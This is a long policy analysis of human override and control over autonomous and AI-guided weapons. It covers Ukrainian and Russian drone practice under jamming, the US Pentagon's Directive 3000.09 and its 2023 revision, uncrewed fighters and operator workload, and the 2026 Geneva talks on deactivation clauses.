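The ministry's own statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen to ten times their number at the start of the year. Extra launches alone could produce that rise, so the figure is evidence of greater use but very weak evidence of a higher hit rate. The ministry adds that a human still decides on each strike. This is true for a drone that locks on, but how much control it gives the human depends on what they could see when deciding.

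Locking on from further away makes the drone harder to jam but gives the pilot a worse view of the target. Through a camera that covers 120 degrees with 1,280 pixels, a vehicle 6 metres long is about 37 pixels wide from 100 metres and about 7 from 500 metres. Seven pixels might show that something is a vehicle, but hardly whether it is an ambulance. A narrower lens or a scout drone overhead helps, but enemy jamming still pushes armies to lock on from further away.

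### Software that finds its own target

The most complete answer to jamming is a drone that looks for targets itself. Somebody loads example images and an area or route, and the software compares camera images with the examples and attacks a match. The operator's control ends at launch unless a link is working. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a compromise: the operator guides the drone to the right area, and it searches only there if contact fails. He thinks a drone sent 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. In the same article, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman points out that the software matches pictures and does not understand a situation as an operator would.

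Both armies have moved in this direction. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, in the Sumy region. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reports that the drone could recognise and strike predefined targets. RBC-Ukraine adds that examiners found an Nvidia computer and an infrared camera. The drone also had a radio modem for video and commands, so it was equipped for both remote control and independent attack.

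RSIS (2026) describes Ukraine's own drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres as homing in semi-autonomously. Analysts identified 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That count excludes misses and does not show how often a person had chosen the specific vehicle that was hit.

The most serious allegation is that on 6 July 2026, in Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. It comes from an opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), and needs corroboration. It is also hard to prove, because a recognition computer in the wreck shows what the drone could do, but only a record of the flight would show whether a person was steering it at the end.

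### The Geran: a stored route, then a live picture

Long-range drones have gone the other way in one respect, because Russia has added links to the Geran-2, a domestically built version of the Shahed-136 that began without any. UNIAN's *Дістають на 175 км углиб тилу* explains that the early ones flew to stored coordinates, which worked against buildings but not against trains. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* counts at least 57,549 Russian long-range drone launches between January and October, including decoys.

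Most of what outsiders know about the newer control links comes from wreckage. Ukraine's military intelligence takes fallen drones apart and publishes the parts it finds. The agency serves one side in the war, but recovered parts are fairly solid evidence. Outsiders can't tell from them whether the link worked on that flight, or how many other drones carry one.

Luftlage's analyst study *Networking the Shahed* reports that by mid-2025, debris and in-flight footage showed Geran-2s with thermal cameras and modems, which let an operator keep a drone circling and choose a target. A jet-powered Geran-3 that Ukrainians recovered intact on 16 September 2025 also had a camera, live video and a modem, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia's undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*. The same equipment has since appeared in the faster Geran-4 and Geran-5.

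The modems form a mesh network, in which every drone also relays signals for the others. The Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'* describes chains that start at ground stations near the front or the border and pass commands and video from drone to drone. If a jammer cuts off one relay, the network tries to reroute the signal. The radios also keep changing frequency, so the jammer has to cover a wider band. Each relay adds delay and reduces the data rate. Russia relied more heavily on this method after February 2026, when SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces had been using.

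dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* attributes the headline figure, 150 to 175 kilometres of live control, to the Kyiv think tank KI Insights. That is enough to reach Kyiv from the Belarusian border. It is less than a fifth of the Geran-5's range of 1,000 kilometres, so on a long flight the drone still spends most of its time beyond anyone's control.

Like FPVs, drones on the network can lose their link near the target, because they descend out of their relays' line of sight. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told The Kyiv Independent that when Russia hit a Kyiv business centre in September 2026, it avoided this problem by having a second drone circle nearly 3 kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming the attack. *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios*, published by bne IntelliNews, describes another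 solution, in which a Geran's operator locks on to a locomotive from about a kilometre away and the drone then steers itself.

Russia has added these links to hit more targets. *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes operators flying drones up behind trains to strike the locomotive or a tank wagon. The US Navy added a link to the Tomahawk for much the same reason.

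Even with live video, an operator can have little control over a missile launch. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (2026) describes a Geran-2 variant that carries a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The operator steers by video, starts the missile's cooling system and opens its cover. Cable ties hold the trigger down, so the missile launches itself as soon as its seeker locks on to an aircraft. After opening the cover, the operator can prevent a launch only by steering the seeker away from the aircraft.

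Russia has made drones that follow a stored route harder to jam. Its newer drones carry antennas with 16 or 32 elements, which can ignore signals from a jammer's direction. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* describes Susanin, a system that compares camera images with pictures of the route in the drone's memory. A drone navigating this way needs no outside signal, so there is no navigation signal to jam. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* reports that examiners found both Susanin and a mesh modem in a Geran-5 that landed almost intact, so the drone can fly with or without an operator.

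Figures on how many long-range drones get through reflect air defences more than control links. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the British institute RUSI, use a rate of 8 to 10 per cent for cheap long-range strikes. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his side was shooting down 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds and at least 80 per cent of jet-powered ones. President Zelensky had reported only about 55 per cent for jet drones in September. Defences may well have improved that fast, but both men have reasons to sound confident. None of these figures separates drones with a live operator from drones without one, so they don't show what the link adds.

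### What it costs to keep the pilot connected

Jamming gives armies a financial reason to remove the pilot from the last part of the flight. An extra that defeats jamming pays for itself if jamming would otherwise stop a large enough share of drones. The rough calculation below assumes that a radio FPV drone costs $350, the low-end price that The Kyiv Independent gives. The cable and Starlink prices come from UA.News, and the $100 for a lock-on module is only an illustration.

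| Addition to the drone | Extra cost | Pays once jamming stops more than | Pilot's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km of cable at the old price | $120 | 26% of radio drones | Until impact |
| 30 km of cable at the new price | $1,000 | 74% | Until impact |
| Starlink terminal | $300 | 46% | Until impact, with some delay |
| Lock-on module | $100 | 22% | Until the lock |

When fibre was cheap, an army paid almost nothing extra to keep its pilots in control until the end of the flight. At the new price, the lock-on module is far more cost-effective in most conditions. This comparison leaves out the crew's time and danger, which favour the type of drone that hits most often, and the fibre drone's lower speed, which counts against it. Starlink has a different weakness, which is that its owner can switch it off, as Russia found.

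Better radios may help operators keep control under jamming. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tested FPV drones from eight manufacturers at up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of jamming and reports that some completed every test. It gives no hit rate, so it is hard to say how much these drones improve on older models.

An operator cannot rely on a control link to stop a weapon that continues its attack when the link is jammed. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone usually crashes short of its target when it loses the link. The army loses the drone, and the crash can leave live explosive in a field, but the drone seldom completes an attack that the pilot wanted to stop. The danger to bystanders comes mainly from drones designed to overcome jamming by continuing without the link.

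The danger depends on the remedy for jamming. Locking onto a target at 300 metres removes the pilot's control for about ten seconds, but the pilot has already seen the target and not much is likely to change in that time. I think this is a defensible response to jamming. Software that searches a road for trucks removes the pilot's control before anyone has seen the target. Jamming is a much weaker justification for this when a cable can maintain control out to 30 kilometres and a chain of relays out to 150. An army can reasonably reply that both are expensive and that the enemy shoots down relays, but it would then be giving up control to save money and drones, which is a weaker justification than being left no choice by the enemy.

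## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the uncrewed fighter

The American military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Department of Defense replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions set out what the department's staff must build into a weapon, how they must test it and whose permission they need. Neither bans any category of weapon or requires a control link that lasts for the whole flight.

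### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Only one category, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, has an override in its definition. An operator can step in and end its attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

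The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group." The 2023 version gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as one model of tank. A crew that sends a Harpy to find any radar of a certain type has therefore not selected a target as the directive uses the term.

Homing missiles that nobody can recall count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the acquisition basket, the limited space within which the missile's seeker can detect targets. For a missile like the AMRAAM, these procedures take the place of a control link.

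The table classifies several weapons under the 2023 definitions as if the American military used all of them. These classifications are unofficial interpretations.

| Weapon | Category | Must a person be able to intervene after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk flying to a stored target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| AMRAAM | Semi-autonomous | No |
| FPV drone locked on to a vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
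| Harop whose operator approves each attack | Semi-autonomous | Only to select the target |
| Harpy searching for radars | Autonomous | No, but senior officials must approve the weapon |
| Patriot in an automatic mode | Operator-supervised | Yes, to end the engagement |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, so it did not apply to the Shadow that flew to Colorado in 2017. It excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, which makes sense because a person is already steering them. It also excludes mines, which other rules govern, but that exclusion is harder to justify in terms of human control. In Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it.

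### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, notes in his annotated copy of the revision (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023) that this phrase did not change. He writes that changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations.

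The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit. The operator of a gun that shoots down rockets over a base has a few seconds to act, and requiring a separate decision for each rocket would get people killed. The same requirement would be reasonable for a drone that circles over a town all afternoon.

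The phrase sets no minimum level of human judgment. A commander can exercise judgment from an office, hours before launch, by approving a search area, and if that is enough, almost any weapon would comply. Human Rights Watch has criticized both versions for not making clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

It also objects that the revision deleted several references to "control". The 2012 text listed "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" among the dangers that testing should minimise, and the 2023 text drops the phrase from that passage. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. That difference matters here. For example, a pilot who fires an AMRAAM has exercised judgment but a moment later has no control over the missile.

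### When a weapon must stop

Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 rule limited only time. Scharre takes the addition of area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

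This rule works without a link because the weapon's own clock and navigation detect when it has reached a limit. If an operator can be reached, the weapon can request permission to continue. If the link is dead, it cannot receive permission and has to stop. A lost link therefore has the same effect as it does on a system that needs approval for each attack.

The commander, however, sets the limits, and the directive gives no maximum. Nine hours over a circle with a ten-kilometre radius would comply if the commander intended it. The rule also doesn't cover events inside the limits, such as the family's arrival beside the truck in the farmyard example.

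The rule also limits attacks but not flight. The Reaper that headed for Tajikistan in 2009 could have crossed the border without breaking the rule, as long as it attacked nothing on the other side. A weapon must determine its position correctly to follow the rule, so an enemy who sends it false satellite signals can make it keep to the wrong area.

The directive relies on testing to show that weapons will stay within these limits. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" this, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. No test can prove that a weapon will always do so, so the new wording may be more realistic. The 2023 text doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, but it makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for setting minimum thresholds for reliability.

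### Procedures for switching functions off

Both versions of the directive require an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", but they don't specify when operators must be able to deactivate those functions. A crew that can turn off a missile's automatic search mode only before launch has a procedure for deactivating a function, but no way to stop the missile after launch.

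The strongest wording comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text incorporates. One of them calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If "deployed" covers a weapon in flight, an AI-guided weapon would need either a control link or software that detects its own mistakes and stops. If "deployed" refers to a type of weapon already in service, the military could comply by grounding that type after an accident. The principles apply only to AI, so they might not cover a Harpy-like weapon that matches radio frequencies by a fixed rule.

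### What happened to the lost-link clause

The 2012 directive had one provision specifically for a failed control link. It required designers to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

The directive's clause on lost links protected people against a drone that starts choosing targets after its link fails, but not against changes around a target already chosen. If a crew selected a truck at noon and lost the link at 12:20, the drone could still attack the truck even if a family's car had since pulled up beside it.

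The 2023 text does not contain this clause. The corresponding paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone built to pick its own targets when jamming cuts its link has such a mode, so its developers must get senior approval. Scharre says that many existing weapons, including the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, have modes with different levels of autonomy, and that the new wording makes clear that any autonomous mode requires review.

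The practical change is smaller than it looks, because the 2012 clause only set a condition for avoiding senior review, and officials could approve a weapon that failed to meet it. But the old clause was useful because it described what a weapon must not do when its link fails, so a tester could cut the link and watch. The new paragraph depends on what the designers intended. A drone that starts choosing targets because of a software fault has no intended autonomous mode, so only the directive's general rules about minimising failures apply to it. Those rules list degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. But the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington shows how easily a fault can hide in lost-link software, and a specific rule would have been a better reason to look for one.

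### Senior approval

A weapon that can select its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Both times, the officials check, among other things, that the design meets the rules on time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, which can correct later flights but not the one in progress.

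The 2023 text widened the exemption for some supervised weapons. In 2012 it covered local defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. Scharre points out that those people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons placed away from the base they defend, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. With nobody beside the weapon, the operator can intervene only through a link, and the revision added no rule about how reliable that link must be for these weapons.

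The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 directive drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon the department acquires or modifies.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review process is. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When journalists asked again after the revision, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The lack of reviews could mean that the department built nothing that needed one, that developers avoided designs that would, or that they were too quick to classify weapons as exempt.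 The 2023 text makes such lenient classification harder, because officials must now document each decision that a weapon doesn't need review.

Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but does not forbid anything. The extra pages include a flowchart that helps weapons developers find out what to submit and to whom.

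### The order to rewrite the policy

In 2026 the government moved to revise the directive again. In January the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. The military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees AI that starts actions by itself while people monitor it, an arrangement called a human on the loop. Targeting work often takes place before anyone launches a weapon, and Just Security argues that the directive fits this work badly because the directive's definitions focus on the weapon.

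The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action "as needed". The definition doesn't state whether people must be able to take that action during an attack, so a military could arguably satisfy it by studying a bad strike the next morning and changing the software.

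The memorandum is more specific about who else may hold an override, ordering agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that can switch off its software remotely has an override, and a commander in battle has good reason to object to that. The order came after a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop its contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's measures against the company unprecedented.

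The 90 days ran out on 3 September, which matches the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December. In mid-November Rabechault and Zamora still described the American standard as appropriate levels of human judgment, which would fit either an unrevised directive or a revised one that kept the phrase. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public guide to what American policy requires on override.

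On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army issued guidance the next day to speed up autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, so they can be fielded by fiscal year 2028.

Monitoring of the Pentagon's AI projects may not keep up with their deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on six had identified risks in using theirs in operations.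 Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so the problem probably isn't confined to those projects.

### Uncrewed fighters under these rules

The directive will be harder to apply to the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters than to a missile, because they carry missiles of their own and are meant to fly where an enemy will jam them. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft and plans for pilots in crewed fighters to assign them tasks, such as scouting ahead or attacking a particular aircraft, while onboard software flies them.

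Anduril said after the YFQ-44A's first flight that nobody had flown it with a stick and throttle, and that its operator was "on the loop" and not in it. This describes only how the aircraft flies. A person could still have to approve every shot from an aircraft that steers itself.

Suppose a pilot has sent two uncrewed fighters 50 kilometres ahead and the enemy starts jamming. If the pilot has already told one of them to attack a particular bomber, it may still do so without a link. Both versions of the directive allow this because a person selected the target.

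Under the 2012 clause, a semi-autonomous fighter could not attack a different enemy aircraft that appeared after the link failed. Under the 2023 text, the Air Force could build a fighter that does so, if the three officials approved the autonomous mode. The fighter would still have to stay within its commander's limits on time and area, and break off if it reached them with its link still jammed.

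Self-defence is the least settled case. The 2023 exemption removes the need for senior review when a supervised weapon selects and attacks "materiel" targets to defend an uncrewed vehicle. Materiel means equipment, not people, but Scharre includes aircraft among his examples, and an enemy fighter has a pilot inside. He also notes that this exemption doesn't require the weapon to be intercepting an urgent or overwhelming attack, as the rule for defending crewed bases and vehicles does.

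The exemption still requires an operator who can intervene. A fighter that has lost its link has no operator who can do so, and it arguably loses the exemption when it most needs to defend itself. The Pentagon could argue that the definition concerns how the weapon was designed, which jamming does not change. The weapon would then still count as "supervised" even though nobody could reach it. A revised directive ought to settle this, because the answer determines whether a jammed fighter may shoot at a crewed aircraft without anyone having reviewed that mode.

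### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Even a perfect link is of little use if the operator is too busy to judge each attack. Just Security reports that Anduril markets its Altius drones as teams under a single operator, who in practice still decides whether to attack each target. With more drones to control, the operator has less time for each decision, which makes it a weaker safeguard.

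Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many missiles one person can supervise. On a two-screen simulator, 42 US Navy personnel each redirected missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, and the experimenters set their number at 8, 12 or 16. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The result resembles findings from air traffic control, where controllers cope with 10 or 11 aircraft much better than with 17.

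A pilot in a crewed fighter would probably manage far fewer than 12, because the Navy participants sat in a quiet room and had no aircraft of their own to fly. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew one simulated drone and then two. An autopilot and spoken alerts both reduced the pilots' workload and improved their performance, so the number one person can handle depends a good deal on how much of the work is automated.

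A much larger field trial seems to suggest the opposite. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe exercises at a military training site, where one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground and flying robots. The commander completed the missions, even though estimates of their workload often crossed the threshold for overload. But completing a mission doesn't show that a commander would notice when one robot in a hundred is about to make a mistake, which is when an override is needed.

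The limit falls quickly in combat because each aircraft needs attention more often. If an aircraft can go four minutes without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, it takes up 30 seconds in every 270, or about 11 per cent of the operator's time. Nine such aircraft would take up all of the operator's time, and six would take up about 67 per cent, just under the threshold that Cummings and Guerlain found. If the fighting becomes more intense and each aircraft can go only two minutes without attention, its share rises to 20 per cent, and the operator can manage only three.

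This assumes that the aircraft need help at different times. If six aircraft need help independently, two or more would need it at once about 14 per cent of the time. But an enemy attack makes them all need it together. If all six find a target at the same moment and the operator takes 30 seconds over each, the last aircraft waits two and a half minutes before the operator looks at its target. If the system requires approval, that aircraft holds its fire and may lose the target. If the system instead gives the operator 20 seconds to object, all six attacks go ahead before the operator has finished examining the first, so the operator can lose the veto even while every link is working.

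### Fighting without communications

Military leaders who favour autonomy expect an enemy such as China to jam their links from the first day, which would make an uncrewed fighter that can do nothing without permission an expensive target. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told The New York Times in 2023 that leaving individual decisions to machines could be the difference between winning and losing, and that an enemy who allowed this would have a huge advantage over a country that did not. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senior leaders also argue that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

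The argument about competitors is weaker than the one about jamming. If an enemy builds a weapon that chooses badly, that may be a reason to build a defence against it, but not to copy it. The war in Ukraine has shown that jamming is a real constraint, and a rule requiring a permanent link would let anyone with a strong enough transmitter force a whole squadron to return to base.

Human Rights Watch thinks the directive allows far too much. It wants to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them under such control. The directive contains neither ban, and officials can approve an autonomous weapon that targets people. Human Rights Watch adds that the policy covers only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has used armed drones. In Geneva, the United States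 has opposed the kind of new treaty the group wants.

The group's objection to the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" is less persuasive. The group worries that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but no longer covers unintended damage to other things. However, the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which is most of what the group fears losing.

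Its central and stronger complaint is that the directive relies on reviews that outsiders cannot inspect, under a standard that nobody has defined. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that there were no reports of the United States deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no official statement that it had not. By November, Rabechault and Zamora reported that analysts believed autonomous weapons had been used in American attacks on Iran. The accounts may differ only because people define "autonomous" differently, which makes it hard for the public to have confidence in either.

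The two sides disagree more about whether a jammed fighter may search for a new target than about whether it may finish attacking a bomber its pilot chose. The 2012 clause allowed it to finish the attack but not to choose a new target, and under that rule the Air Force would miss some opportunities. An uncrewed fighter searching for military aircraft high over open sea, in an area closed to airliners, is unlikely to meet many civilians, and tight limits on time and area might protect them well enough. Those limits would not be enough over a road full of trucks, but the public text of the directive allows officials to approve searches in both places.

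## The Geneva talks of 2026: must a human be able to stop the weapon throughout its flight?

The Pentagon's directive binds only the American military. Governments discuss common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

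In 2023 these countries gave a group of governmental experts three years to work out what an agreement on autonomous weapons should contain, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, describes its work in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts met for 30 days in all and argued over a "rolling text", a draft that he first proposed in 2024 and kept revising. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* notes that all the major military powers take part. Delegates spent whole days on single phrases because the group's reports, though not binding, could become the basis of a treaty, or could become customary law if states follow them long enough out of a sense of legal duty.

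### Which weapons the draft covered

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. By September 2026 the experts had agreed to exclude a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or specific group of targets. A cruise missile fired at stored coordinates is therefore outside the text, which does not address whether somebody can stop it.

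According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that a particular formation the attackers have identified counts as a specific group under this exception, but a class of objects from which the weapon makes its own choice does not. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, so a searching Harpy falls under both sets of rules.

Brazil thought the exception was too broad. It wanted to exempt a weapon only if its users had also determined the circumstances of the attack, because otherwise a weapon with a known target would be exempt even if nobody could predict the conditions in which it would strike. Israel replied that a person has already made the critical judgment by picking the target. The strike on the school at Minab is a difficult case for Israel's view, since planners had picked that site and the Tomahawks would have been exempt, but nobody in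 the chain knew it was a school.

### The deactivation clause

For the weapons it covers, the December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures states should take to ensure it. One is to make sure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry mechanisms that automatically destroy, deactivate or neutralise them.

The "and/or" allows a weapon to have a switch that somebody can use in time, an automatic mechanism, or both. An automatic mechanism alone needs no control link, so a loitering munition with no receiver would comply if a timer blew it up at the end of its flight.

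In the farmyard example from the opening section, a timer set for one o'clock would satisfy the clause but would not protect the family that drives in at 12:31. The two halves of the clause deal with different dangers, since a switch can stop an attack that has become wrong, whereas a timer stops a weapon from remaining dangerous after its task is over. Even the first half is vague, because it does not name a person who must be able to deactivate the weapon, and "timely" could mean within seconds or by the end of the day.

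The language about self-destruction resembles the convention's rules on mines, where leftover weapons are the main problem, but the December draft sets no failure rate or time limit. The amended mines protocol sets both. For anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance, no more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

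The clause had changed by 1 September 2026, when the experts held their main debate on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered that day, describes the clause as an ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon and urges governments to keep it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of that afternoon's debate, records two proposals from the United States and one from China to loosen the clause.

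| Version | What it called for | Could a weapon with no control link comply? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Timely deactivation, an automatic mechanism, or both | Yes, with a timer |
| Draft debated on 1 September 2026 | An ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time | Probably, if a timer counts as neutralising it |
| China's proposal | Deactivation and self-destruction features where needed | Yes |
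| First US proposal | Feasible measures to disable a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose | Yes, with a timer |
| Second US proposal | Feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, or otherwise to monitor and intervene | Yes, where a link is not feasible |

The second American proposal is the only one of the five that mentions cancelling an attack, which is a little surprising because the United States opposes a binding treaty. The Americans offered it in reply to Ireland's worry that a long time could pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's effects. But they said that intervention is sometimes not feasible, and they did not include it among the measures they consider always necessary.

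The effect of the American wording depends on when a team has to judge what is feasible. After launch, intervention is never feasible for a weapon built without a receiver, but at the design stage it is feasible to include a receiver in most loitering munitions. The wording does not settle which moment counts, so it allows the same narrow and wide readings as Article 57.

### What the September report kept

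The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session, officially on 4 September but, according to Human Rights Watch, in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) alongside the earlier drafts.

According to the chair's summary, the report defines the weapons, confirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and requires control and human judgment to comply with that law. It also specifies how people exercise that control and lists measures for doing so, for reducing risk, and for holding people accountable.

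According to Human Rights Watch, the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported passages. At the United Nations meeting that prepared the November conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch may overstate one loss. It writes that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, but the chair's summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, which is somewhat broader.

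Neither account gives the final wording of the deactivation clause. It probably does not require a control link, because none of the versions under discussion in September required one, and the countries pressing hardest for changes wanted a weaker clause.

The deactivation clause is part of a list of measures in the report, and delegates disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Ireland, Belgium and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. South Korea, Israel, Canada and the United States regarded the measures as examples to use where they help. On this view, a state could accept even the strictest deactivation clause and then decide that it did not suit a particular weapon.

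### Keeping the capacity to act

The fiercest argument was about a neighbouring paragraph on control. On the morning of 1 September the chair proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's expected effects that using the weapon will comply with the law. Direct control would include steering the weapon or supervising it in flight, and indirect control would include limits people set beforehand.

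Ireland feared that this let one decision before activation stand in for human judgment indefinitely. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, it proposed also requiring that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the system's operation. The Irish delegate argued that a determination made at the start is worth less the longer a weapon operates alone. He added that the proposed condition did not require constant direct human control and that existing military practice already met it.

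Norway and Pakistan took Ireland's side. Norway pointed out that Article 57 obliges attackers to take constant care, which means reassessing when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Suppose a commander studies an area thoroughly, sends a searching weapon into it for six hours, and learns in the third hour that an ambulance convoy is heading there. The commander has been careful, but without a link or some other way to stop the weapon, that care does not protect the convoy. Pakistan objected that the chair's wording would excuse the state in such a case because somebody had made a determination in good faith.

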